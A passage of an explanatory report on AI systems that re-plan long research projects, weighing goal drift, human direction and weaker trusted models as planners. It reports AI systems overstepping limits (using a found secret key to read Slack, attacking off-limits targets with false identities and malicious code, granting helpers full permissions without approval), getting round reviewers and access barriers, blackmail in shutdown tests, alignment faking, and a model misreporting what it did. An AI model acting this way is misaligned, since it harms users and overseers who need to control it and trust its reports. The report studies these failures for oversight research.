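Menon and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the decision 30 experiment. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote the original prompt to ask for low emissions and watched the next ten quarters. They didn't announce the change, and they left the record of the model's earlier decisions in place.

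The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, but the version of Claude that reasoned in writing usually switched. Hardly any model mixed the two goals.

A model that keeps pursuing profit after its instructions change may be imitating its earlier actions rather than defending its goal. Menon and colleagues could not tell whether these models had missed the edit or noticed it and decided to follow the earlier record. The messages in the last ten quarters also argued for profit, which gave the models another reason to keep pursuing it. Imitation would also explain why agents lost their goals in the other experiments. An agent that copies its past actions will keep pursuing an old goal after an edit, and will lose its real goal after a long detour. If imitation is the main cause, reasoning before acting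 and a cleaner record should help with both problems, and the results for reasoning models mostly fit this.

A re-planner also has to recognise who may change its goal. In another test, the main prompt set profit as the goal, and a user's message immediately afterwards set low emissions as the goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the main prompt every time, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. The researchers had found Gemini easy to redirect by editing its prompt, but apparently a less authoritative message could redirect it too. Funders could easily correct a re-planner like this, but a worker's report could also easily change its goal without authorisation.

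### Scattered errors in long runs

Losing a goal and clinging to it both involve heading steadily towards something. The "hot mess" study by Hägele and colleagues, which found that errors become less consistent as models reason and act for longer, concerns a less purposeful kind of failure. Its measure is

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a re-planner should spend 20 percent of its budget on control experiments. One model averages 17 percent with a variance of 1, so its error (squared bias plus variance) is 9 + 1 = 10, and its incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 0.1. Another averages 19 percent with a variance of 9, so its error is also 10, but its incoherence is 0.9. The first model consistently underspends, as if it undervalued controls, while most of the second model's error is erratic variation.

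Long tasks also tend to be hard, so Hägele and colleagues compared repeated runs of the same task to check whether difficulty alone explained the finding. When the model took more actions than usual, its errors were noticeably more scattered, although it succeeded about as often as in shorter runs. In a separate experiment, they trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards a target. As network size increased, the networks improved faster at identifying the target than at following a steady path to it. This is some evidence that models may understand a long-term goal well before they can pursue it reliably.

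The study used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and tasks with clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues say that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could become the main kind as models improve. That is a real possibility for a re-planner rewarded for striking research results. Scattered errors are also harder to average out in a real project, because people can't undo an order for the wrong chemicals and try again.

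### When the goal itself is under threat

The trading agents received criticism, but nobody threatened to shut them down. Anthropic's 2025 experiments on "agentic misalignment" added that threat, and gave models an assigned goal and control of email at a fictional company. Models from several developers sometimes blackmailed the executive who planned to shut them down. The scenarios were designed to leave the models few other ways to protect their goals, so the results are better evidence that models can blackmail than of how often they would.

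Arike and colleagues point to two related findings from 2024. Models given a strong goal in their prompt sometimes pursued it covertly. In a study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus tried to keep its values from changing even though no prompt had told it to protect them. The second finding is more worrying for a re-planner, because editing the plan record would not remove such values. The drift experiments did not test for them, because every goal in those experiments came from a prompt.

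### Keeping the goal but exceeding the permission

By late 2026, developers were measuring a failure that falls between losing a goal and defending it. The agent wants to finish the job it was given, meets a barrier, and goes round it. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, the company compares this model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
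|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or an access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system when its assigned problem was nearly impossible | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak during office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |

These tests bear directly on whether a system that is good at overcoming obstacles will treat people's restrictions as obstacles too. GPT-5.6 Sol often did, and Astra did so much less often. OpenAI built the reviewer and warning tests after Astra had finished training, so Astra could not have practised on them. But the tests ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and many situations were designed to tempt the model.

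In a more ordinary setting, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the last turn. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. If each of the 600 worker tasks in the twelve-week project carried the same risk, the chance of at least one such flag would be about 31 percent with Astra and 55 percent with Sol. The monitor found no case where the behaviour was part of a broader misaligned plan, but the models had little opportunity to develop one because they redid only one turn of each task.

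OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to agents being eager to finish and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra found a running service's secret key and used it to read workplace messages on Slack. It would have scored perfectly on a test of goal drift because it was still working on the notifications.

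The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. Its methods included inventing false identities and making useful contributions to a software project so that its developers would later accept malicious code. This resembles what short horizons are supposed to discourage, since the benefit of the early steps came only later. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first (81 percent), but sometimes (27 percent) went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A re-planner that runs overnight could easily ask for permission when nobody is there to answer.

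These results may depend on whether the model thinks the situation is real. Astra often considered that the institute's exercise might be a simulation, and it may have attacked only because it thought nobody would be harmed. The same suspicion could also make a model behave unusually well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of its samples at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore gave little weight to the low rates of misbehaviour it saw. In the coding simulation, Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol after OpenAI excluded the cases where either model mentioned a test, so awareness of being tested probably doesn't explain all of the improvement there.

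### The model that OpenAI did not release

The next version was worse in some of these respects. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, Wall Street Journal) describes a model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become worse in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead without asking permission, and at times used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second area "scope authorization".

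This combination adds to the worry about re-planners, because a model that works alone for longer gives people fewer chances to notice that it has exceeded its instructions and makes them rely more on its own account of what it did. The case also fits Soares's prediction that skill at long tasks will come with a tendency to push past people. But GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and overstepped much less, so greater capability does not always have this effect. OpenAI credits that improvement to changes throughout training, from choosing data to grading the model's behaviour. GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have been too persistent in finishing other people's tasks, and nothing in Jain's description suggests that it was defending a goal of its own.

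### Planners that only hand out work

The agents in all these experiments did the work themselves. A re-planner that only assigns tasks would need a worker to read a secret key or buy the wrong shares, and the worker might refuse. The re-planner also sees short reports instead of a long history of its own actions, so it may have less to imitate. But it depends on those reports, which may come from weaker models that have already drifted.

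Such a re-planner could still exceed its authority by giving others too many permissions. In another case that OpenAI flagged, a user asked Astra to set up an hourly helper to repair failing code checks and merge the repairs once they met certain conditions. Astra gave the helper every action available in the connected chat, code and task systems, turned off the requirement to approve each action, and scheduled it to run. The helper could then have done a great deal of damage while still following its instructions.

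Researchers could test whether taking away a planner's tools makes it safer by giving the same model the same project twice, once with its own tools and once with only workers to instruct. They could change the goal halfway through each run, then measure how much of the remaining budget still went to the old goal and how many permissions the planner granted without approval. None of the experiments described here made this comparison. The trading simulations come closest in length, with up to 64 quarters of decisions before the goal changed, but the agent always had just two goals to choose between and could easily tell which shares served each one. At decision 30 of the battery project, a re-planner might believe that one more week on battery life was the best way to achieve faster charging, and its overseer might struggle to tell whether it was right.

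## Can people do the re-planning?

If an overseer can't judge a model's plans, a person could make the plans instead. Christiano makes the best case for this in *Implicit consequentialism*, a very short text last updated in 2016. He imagines a machine that always acts as its user would instruct. If the user is a consequentialist, someone who chooses actions for their results, then the machine is one too. But all the reasoning about results happens in the user's head, and the machine only amplifies it. Building the machine introduces no new goal, so nobody has to specify its goals and risk getting them wrong.

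In the battery project, a scientist would make all sixty decisions and the AI workers would carry them out. The project would still steer towards a better battery through every setback, so it would pass Soares's test for wanting, but she would be steering it. Funders who wanted faster charging instead would have to persuade her, and people already have some experience persuading colleagues.

Christiano had two reservations. The machine may be optimising for something internally, and its developers have optimised it too, so its behaviour may reflect more than what the user wants. The user's own reasoning is also imperfect, and she may want the AI to do more than she could herself. He was optimistic that people and AI systems could form teams with more foresight than any single system they oversee, though he did not expect this to be easy.

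The second reservation is a bigger problem for a re-planner. A scientist who directs everything can take the project only in directions she can evaluate. If she asks for help going further, she no longer does all the reasoning about the results herself.

### A firm with a human chief

Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) that a person would give up little by staying in charge. They compare a firm run entirely by AI with one that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. The AI systems in the human-led firm have only short-term goals, and they produce things that people can evaluate on their merits, such as a program or a bridge design. But nobody can judge a company's strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Barak and Edelman accept that an AI might one day set such strategies, but they expect it to have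 little advantage over a person with good AI assistance.

Their main reason is that the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model predicts the next few days much better than a simple rule of thumb, but its lead shrinks at longer ranges and eventually disappears. If corporate strategy is mostly about distant events that depend on many people, extra intelligence helps less there than in engineering.

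Barak and Edelman also distinguish between advice that an AI can briefly explain and advice that it can't. An adviser can explain how a decision will improve something people can measure, as in "sell this product at a loss to gain market share". An AI chief executive might have a strategy with no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of what happens along thousands of possible lines of play. People would have to follow the strategy blindly for years to benefit. Barak and Edelman saw little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubted that a company's board would accept one.

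Some of their supporting evidence is weak. In Swedish army entrance tests, men who later ran firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average. Future doctors scored about 1.2 above, though the chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that leadership depends less on the kind of ability that AI will have in abundance. But firms also choose leaders for charisma, contacts and stamina, and choosing for several traits at once lowers the average on each, even if intelligence always helps. The scores also can't show what abilities far outside the human range would add.

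A reader who commented on the essay was surprised to see scientists listed among people with short-term goals. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before anyone knew whether the outline would be useful. Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. The reader added that many companies plan no further ahead than the next quarter.

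This seems to refute the claim that a scientist's work is a series of papers, each judged separately. It is a weaker objection to a human chief, because other mathematicians could read, discuss and work on Hamilton's programme. That makes it more like a plan an adviser has explained than an inexplicable queen sacrifice. Barak and Edelman also argue that checking an argument is usually easier than finding it. For example, undergraduates now learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

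The twelve-week project raises a different problem for their argument. By "long-term" they mean goals that take years and involve a great many people. Twelve weeks of work on one battery may fall in the middle range, where results are neither obvious nor impossible to predict, and where their own reasoning implies that skill helps most. If so, their argument is stronger for presidents and chief executives than for someone who decides every evening which experiment to run next.

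Chess suggests that people may stop being useful for re-planning as programs improve. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a person and a program used to beat programs alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since the arrival of AlphaZero, a much stronger program, presumably because the person no longer added anything. They argue, however, that chess is an unusually closed world where a program can go back to an earlier position and try another move, which also makes it easy to train for. Without going back, if one decision in ten led to a dead end, fewer than one run in 500 would get through sixty decisions, and a system that learned only from finished runs would learn very slowly. But Liu and colleagues also go back to earlier decisions when they train their orchestrator. Research done entirely on a computer often allows this, while a laboratory can't return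 to an earlier state.

### Professional forecasters against bots

Forecasting contests partly test whether AI is better than people at judging what will happen over months. Metaculus, a forecasting website, matches a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie given the variation between questions (p = 0.935). The questions ran from May to August, a period not much longer than the battery project.

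The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reaches a similar conclusion on a second benchmark, which compares AI models with people who have exceptional forecasting records.

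Barak and Edelman would expect a tie if people were already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. A tie could also occur while bots were on their way to overtaking people. The next few seasons should help distinguish these explanations, particularly if someone sorts the questions by how far away the events are. On Barak and Edelman's view, any lead the bots gain should be larger for events two weeks away than for events two years away. This match-up also differs slightly from theirs, which compared AI-assisted people with AI alone.

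Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, so a project with an excellent person doing the re-planning would not yet improve its forecasts by replacing that person with any single bot. A team of all 274 bots did much worse than the team of the ten best bots, losing to the professionals by 12.08 points. A scientist who collects advice from many models therefore needs some way of knowing which to listen to.

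Forecasting on Metaculus tests only part of re-planning, because Metaculus supplies the questions, while someone running a project has to notice that a question needs asking. Still, if the best people and the best bots judge about equally well, keeping a person in charge should do little harm to the quality of those judgements, and the larger drawback is the extra time it takes.

### Sixty half-hours

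Suppose each of the sixty decisions takes the scientist 30 minutes. Together they take 30 hours, or 2.5 hours a week over twelve weeks. Working 40 hours a week, she could in principle direct 16 such projects at once, if she did nothing else and didn't mix them up.

If the workers run 20 times faster, the twelve weeks shrink to 4.2 days, and the same 30 hours of decisions come to about 7 hours a day. A new decision is due every 101 minutes, day and night.

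If she works eight hours a day and the workers wait for her, she can make only four decisions a day, one that is waiting when she arrives and three that come up before she leaves. The project then takes 15 working days, and the workers sit idle for about 70 percent of the time even if she works through the weekends. Three people working in shifts could finish in about five and a half days, but each would have to pick up the project from the previous person's notes. The goal and its history would then be in the plan record instead of one scientist's memory, and people would face the same problems with summarising that models do.

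Even with infinitely fast workers, the project would take at least 30 hours, because the decisions alone take that long. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can't reduce the total below the time the other parts take. Anthropic has already run into this limit, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude writes more code, human review of that code has become the constraint.

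The scientist could save time by making fewer decisions. If a written playbook covers fifty of the sixty, the ten surprising ones will take her five hours in total, or a little over an hour a day at the faster speed. A model could also save her time by working like Christiano's machine, which does what the user *would* say. She wouldn't need to be there, as long as the model could predict what she would decide after half an hour's thought. It could handle the decisions that are easy to predict and consult her about the rest.

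Both shortcuts depend on something recognising unusual decisions. If the model does this, it controls which decisions reach her, and the job will be hardest when a surprise looks like a routine result. Some evidence suggests that models can do part of this job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, found that the coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped itself more often than users interrupted it. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

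### Who directs research now?

The companies that build the models are the furthest along in using them for research, and most of what outsiders know about this comes from those companies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, adds that the rating scale came from Epoch AI, an independent nonprofit, and that AI collaborated on more than 90 percent of the research. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of it.

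A model could lead every two-day task in the battery project while a person made all sixty decisions about what to do next, so the 26 percent figure doesn't show how much re-planning Claude does. The speed of the change is more informative. If Claude went from leading almost none of the work to leading a quarter of it within months, today's division of labour may not last.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In this report's terms, the intern is a worker and people do the re-planning. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it would also work under human supervision.

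About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. If every ten agents needed one half-hour decision a day, people would spend 1,500 hours a day on these decisions, which is full-time work for about 188 people at eight hours each. A large company could manage that. If every ten agents needed twenty such decisions a day, the work would take 3,750 people. In either case, people could not feasibly check every action. Anthropic automatically screens each action before an agent carries it out, and it screened more than a billion that month. At ten seconds per action, one person would need over 300 years to check them all. People can realistically choose the direction of the work and review the actions that automatic screening blocks, which were about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 that month.

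Outsiders have had difficulty checking such accounts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually good access when it examined how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even unredacted, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

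A dispute in biology shows how hard it can be to say who directed a discovery, even after the result is public. Anthropic said in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted to edit genes. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports the response of Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen. He called the finding essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic has said it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot see them.

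If Mestre is right about the guidance, it need not have taken long. The search used about 20,000 agent-hours. Half an hour of a biologist's advice on where to look would be a negligible share of that, but could still have shaped the project more than any other decision. People may therefore mostly choose the direction of such a project even though agents work almost all of the hours.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions in ordinary work, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and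 20 percent of the execution decisions, a split similar to the one in Barak and Edelman's human-led firm.

These sessions were short, though, typically about four exchanges. The study also left out non-interactive use, where a program starts Claude and no person takes part. Such use is a substantial share of activity, and it is where one would expect models to do their own re-planning. Even in the interactive sessions, Claude took about 16 actions between instructions when it made over 80 percent of the planning decisions, compared with about eight when the user kept control of execution.

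### What does human direction add?

Few published experiments isolate the value of human direction. Doing so would require giving the same agents the same project with and without a person making the decisions, and repeating this often enough to average out luck. The Next Web reports that nine of Anthropic's agents closed 97 percent of a performance gap on an AI safety problem, while two human researchers closed 23 percent. But this compares agents with people, so it gives little evidence of whether the agents would have done better or worse with a person in charge. The problem also came with a score to improve, unlike research with a goal such as finding out why cells swell.

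Anthropic tested single decisions by showing models research sessions that stopped just before a person took a wrong turn. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the person did 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Because every session contained a human mistake, the test can't show whether people or models usually choose better. It does suggest a second opinion from a model would catch a fair number of mistakes. Anthropic also cautioned that Claude had not yet shown the taste needed to choose which problems matter most.

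In the Claude Code sessions, users who understood the subject succeeded more often than users who did not. Users the classifier rated as novices at the task reached verified success (success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests) in 15 percent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or better. When a session ran into trouble, experts still reached verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, similar value and the same month, so the difference isn't simply that experts chose easier jobs, but it could still reflect other differences between the users.

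Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. That is encouraging for human re-planning, because it suggests the person in charge needs a working grasp of the field but not necessarily expertise. People also seem to be most useful after something has gone wrong, which is when a project most needs a re-planner. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a similar arrangement in the company's engineering, where people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method.

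### Signing without deciding

A person can also keep the title of re-planner after the work has passed to a model. Imagine that in week one the scientist reads all ten results every evening, asks questions and writes the next day's plan. In week three, she has the model summarise the results and suggest options. By week six, its recommendations have worked out well for a month, so she reads the first paragraph of the summary, sees nothing strange and approves what the model recommends. Nobody decided to hand over the project, and the records still show her approval beside every decision.

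The model now shapes the decision in several ways before it reaches her. She knows only what is in its summary, so if it leaves out the swollen cells from day 10, she cannot ask about them. It may have considered eight experiments and offered three, so she can choose only among those three. It also recommends one and explains why, and a tired reader will tend to accept the recommendation unless she has a reason to disagree. All of this can happen without bad intentions, but a model that did have a hidden preference would get its way without ever disobeying her.

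Here Christiano's best case no longer applies, because the user is no longer the one reasoning about results. The scientist can still veto a plan that looks reckless, but a veto works badly against a plan that looks reasonable and leads slowly in the wrong direction.

The Anthropic study of agent autonomy found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

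That is plausible, and probably how a good manager would behave. The same figures would also fit users who notice obvious failures, such as an agent that has stopped responding, but miss subtle ones. Slow, stuck or excessive behaviour accounted for 17 percent of interruptions. The largest group, 32 percent, supplied missing technical context or corrections. Only 5 percent changed the requirements. That last figure understates how often people re-plan, because they can also change direction with their next prompt. Still, the breakdown suggests that when people interrupt, they are usually correcting the agent's method.

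Human involvement also falls as tasks become more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and experienced users, who trust the agent more, take on harder work. Either way, people are involved in a smaller share of the actions on the long, difficult projects that need a re-planner.

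When Claude Code stopped itself, the most common reason, at 35 percent of those stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This makes the 70 percent figure for planning decisions harder to interpret, because a user's pick from a list that Claude wrote may well count as the user's decision, even though Claude chose the options. The two studies show who gave an instruction or pressed approve, but not whether that person understood the alternatives.

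An approval rate won't settle this either, because a scientist who accepts 57 of 60 recommendations may have an excellent adviser or may have stopped reading. To find out which, her colleagues could pick ten evenings at random when she looks at the workers' raw results and writes down her own decision before seeing the model's recommendation. They could also slip in a few seriously flawed recommendations and count how many she catches. Frequent disagreement wouldn't prove the model wrong, and agreement might mean only that both had missed the same thing, but the exercise would show whether she could still run the project without the model.

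It would also take time. If deciding from raw results takes two hours instead of half an hour, ten such evenings raise her total from 30 hours to 45. That is less than four hours a week over twelve weeks, but if the workers ran 20 times faster, the twelve weeks would shrink to about four days and she would have to work nearly 11 hours a day.

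## Can a weaker, trusted model do the re-planning?

A small AI model could read every raw result at any hour, so it wouldn't delay the project the way a busy scientist does. Developers could choose a *trusted model* for the role, meaning one they judge unlikely to pursue hidden aims, usually because it is too weak to do so successfully. In the battery project, strong models would do the chemistry while a weaker one kept the goal and chose their next tasks.

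A weaker model is easier to trust because scheming is hard. A re-planner that secretly steered the battery project towards its own aim would have to keep that aim through sixty decisions, anticipate what its overseers will check, and give a plausible reason for every choice. A model that loses track of ordinary plans is unlikely to manage this. But honest re-planning also requires holding an aim for twelve weeks and anticipating obstacles, so a model weak enough to trust may be too weak for the job.

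The proposal can still work if some parts of the job need less ability than others. On day 45 the re-planner has to remember that the goal is battery life and notice that the swollen cells from day 10 change the plan. Someone then has to invent a new direction, such as testing whether that supplier's seals leak, and someone has to choose between this and the other proposed experiments. A weak re-planner could leave the inventing to its workers and handle only the choice.

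Remembering the goal is the easiest part to support, since the scaffold can paste a protected copy of it into every call. Weak models need this help. In Menon and colleagues' trading experiments, GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, was the only one that still drifted from its goal under pressure. Noticing surprises is harder to support. Workers can flag them, as in Feng and colleagues' method, but then the re-planner receives only the surprises that a stronger model reports, in that model's words.

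### Small models in charge of strong ones

Small models can already direct stronger ones well on some tasks. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) trains a small language model to direct a collection of tools and other models, including GPT-5. It reports that, on a test of using software functions correctly, the small model did better than an agent that used GPT-5 for every step, even though it called GPT-5 in only about 40 percent of steps. The small model also substantially outperformed earlier methods on difficult questions from many disciplines, at a much lower computing cost, and coped with tasks and tools it had not seen in training.

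In this design, a weak model also consults a strong adviser when it needs one. Recognising that a question is too hard may take much less ability than answering it. If so, a weak re-planner could make the routine decisions itself and ask the adviser about the rest, though it would still have to decide whether to follow the advice.

In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI gave a similar role to a small model, the Conductor. It writes the subtasks for a team of other language models and specifies how they should work together.

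Both projects trained the small model in ways that weaken the case for trusting it, and neither set out to make it trustworthy. *ToolOrchestra* rewarded its model for correct final outcomes, low cost, speed and following the user's preferences about tools. Nielsen and colleagues used reinforcement learning so that the Conductor would learn by itself how to coordinate its workers well, which presumably means they rewarded it for how well the team did.

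A model too weak to work out a scheme can still learn one by trial and error, as the tiny network that blocked the camera in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment did. A small re-planner rewarded for results in week twelve could learn to hoard budget in the same way. Developers who want to rely on a re-planner's weakness should therefore avoid training it on project outcomes, but then the successes of these two systems are weak evidence of how well it will perform.

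Li and colleagues' AgentFlow gives some idea of how much performance is lost by using a weaker planner. Training its small planner on outcomes raised the score about three times as much as replacing that planner with GPT-4o did. But the workers in AgentFlow were copies of the same small model, so the planner never had to interpret the work of a more capable model. Cursor uses its strongest models as planners on much larger projects.

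### Where new directions come from

If the weak re-planner relies on its workers for ideas, its choices can be no better than their proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six language models the research literature of four fields as it stood in 2025, and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with research published in those fields in 2026. As a group, the models took up much the same tasks and methods as the human researchers, but their proposals rarely matched the researchers' concrete approaches.

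Comparing proposals with what people published is an imperfect test, because a good idea that nobody tried would count as a miss. Experts therefore also reviewed proposals without knowing which came from AI. The proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst, which suggests that most of them were weak rather than overlooked opportunities.

The reviewers also found that the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. In the battery project, a weak re-planner would receive several well-written plans each evening, some unlikely to work, and the quality of the writing would do little to help it identify those.

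### Choosing by a score

Choosing is much easier when a measurement can settle the question. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic reported on AI agents that worked as alignment researchers, seeking ways to reduce ten measurable failures, including deception, in small open models. Each method's score was based on what share of the gap it closed between the original model's performance and perfect performance. If a model is honest in 60 percent of cases and a method raises this to 90 percent, the method has closed three quarters of the gap.

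The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The deception method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large and held up in a separate audit of the model's behaviour over several turns of conversation. These checks matter because a method can raise a score without fixing the underlying problem.

A re-planner with a score like this needs little judgement, because it can try every proposal and keep the one that scores highest. A weak trusted model could do that, and it might not even take a model. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that people can give such tasks even to AI systems they don't trust, because anyone can measure how well the systems did. But people still have to decide which metrics are worth improving and interpret surprising results.

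The battery project also has a numerical score, the number of charging cycles before capacity drops. Measuring it takes weeks, so the workers would probably use a faster test that predicts it. If an additive improves the fast test's results without making real batteries last longer, a re-planner that only compares scores will keep choosing that additive. Someone has to notice that the fast test no longer predicts how long the batteries last.

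### Choosing without a score

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can choose between research proposals when there is nothing to measure. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the proposals alone, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

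The test uses 92 pairs of proposals. In each, one researcher had reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Researchers from outside that discussion preferred the same proposal an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researcher in 60 percent of pairs. The lowest-scoring model agreed in about 41 percent, which is no better than guessing. With so few pairs, each model's figure could be off by about ten points either way.

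Judging by the scores, a weak re-planner would probably be poor at judging directions, but only slightly worse than a strong one. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models at general agent tasks, and both scored near chance. Replacing either with a trusted model would sacrifice a good deal of skill at other tasks, but perhaps very little at judging directions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar gap in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's impression, but it fits the idea that judging directions is a separate skill.

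The models may also have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers behind the 77 percent figure had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone. Before any discussion, and counting judgments at every level of confidence, researchers agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time. They may have been better judges than this suggests, since two people who are each right 62 percent of the time, with independent errors, will agree in about 53 percent of cases. The schedule allowed each researcher only about six minutes per proposal alone and four more in discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it could reason for longer, so more effort might help further, but no other model improved consistently with more reasoning.

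Fable 5's score is less encouraging when split by type of pair. Of the 92 pairs, 74 compared proposals for different questions, and Fable 5 got 69 percent of these right. The other 18 compared rival answers to the same question, which is the choice a re-planner faces every evening. If the 69 percent comes from the same runs as the overall 60 percent, Fable 5 got only about four of those 18 right. The sample is very small, but Baig and colleagues found a likely cause. They had told the judges not to dwell on how well a proposal answered the question, but the models did so anyway. When the researchers hid the question, the models' accuracy on same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

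Examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. The models' written justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. In the battery project, a trusted model might likewise learn from the scientist's earlier decisions that she favours electron microscopes, and recommend using one every evening.

### How much of the steering does the judge do?

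Information theory offers a way to estimate how much a fallible judge directs a project. Suppose that the better of two options is equally likely to be either one, and that the judge picks it with probability p whichever it is. Each choice then conveys

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information about which option was better. A perfect judge conveys one bit per choice and a coin toss conveys none. If the errors at different decisions are independent, the bits add up over the sixty decisions:

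| Accuracy | Source of the figure | Bits per choice | Bits over 60 choices | Better option chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fable 5, all pairs | 0.03 | 1.7 | 36 times |
| 69% | Fable 5, pairs from different questions | 0.11 | 6.4 | 41 times |
| 77% | Other researchers | 0.22 | 13.3 | 46 times |
| 100% | A perfect judge | 1 | 60 | 60 times |

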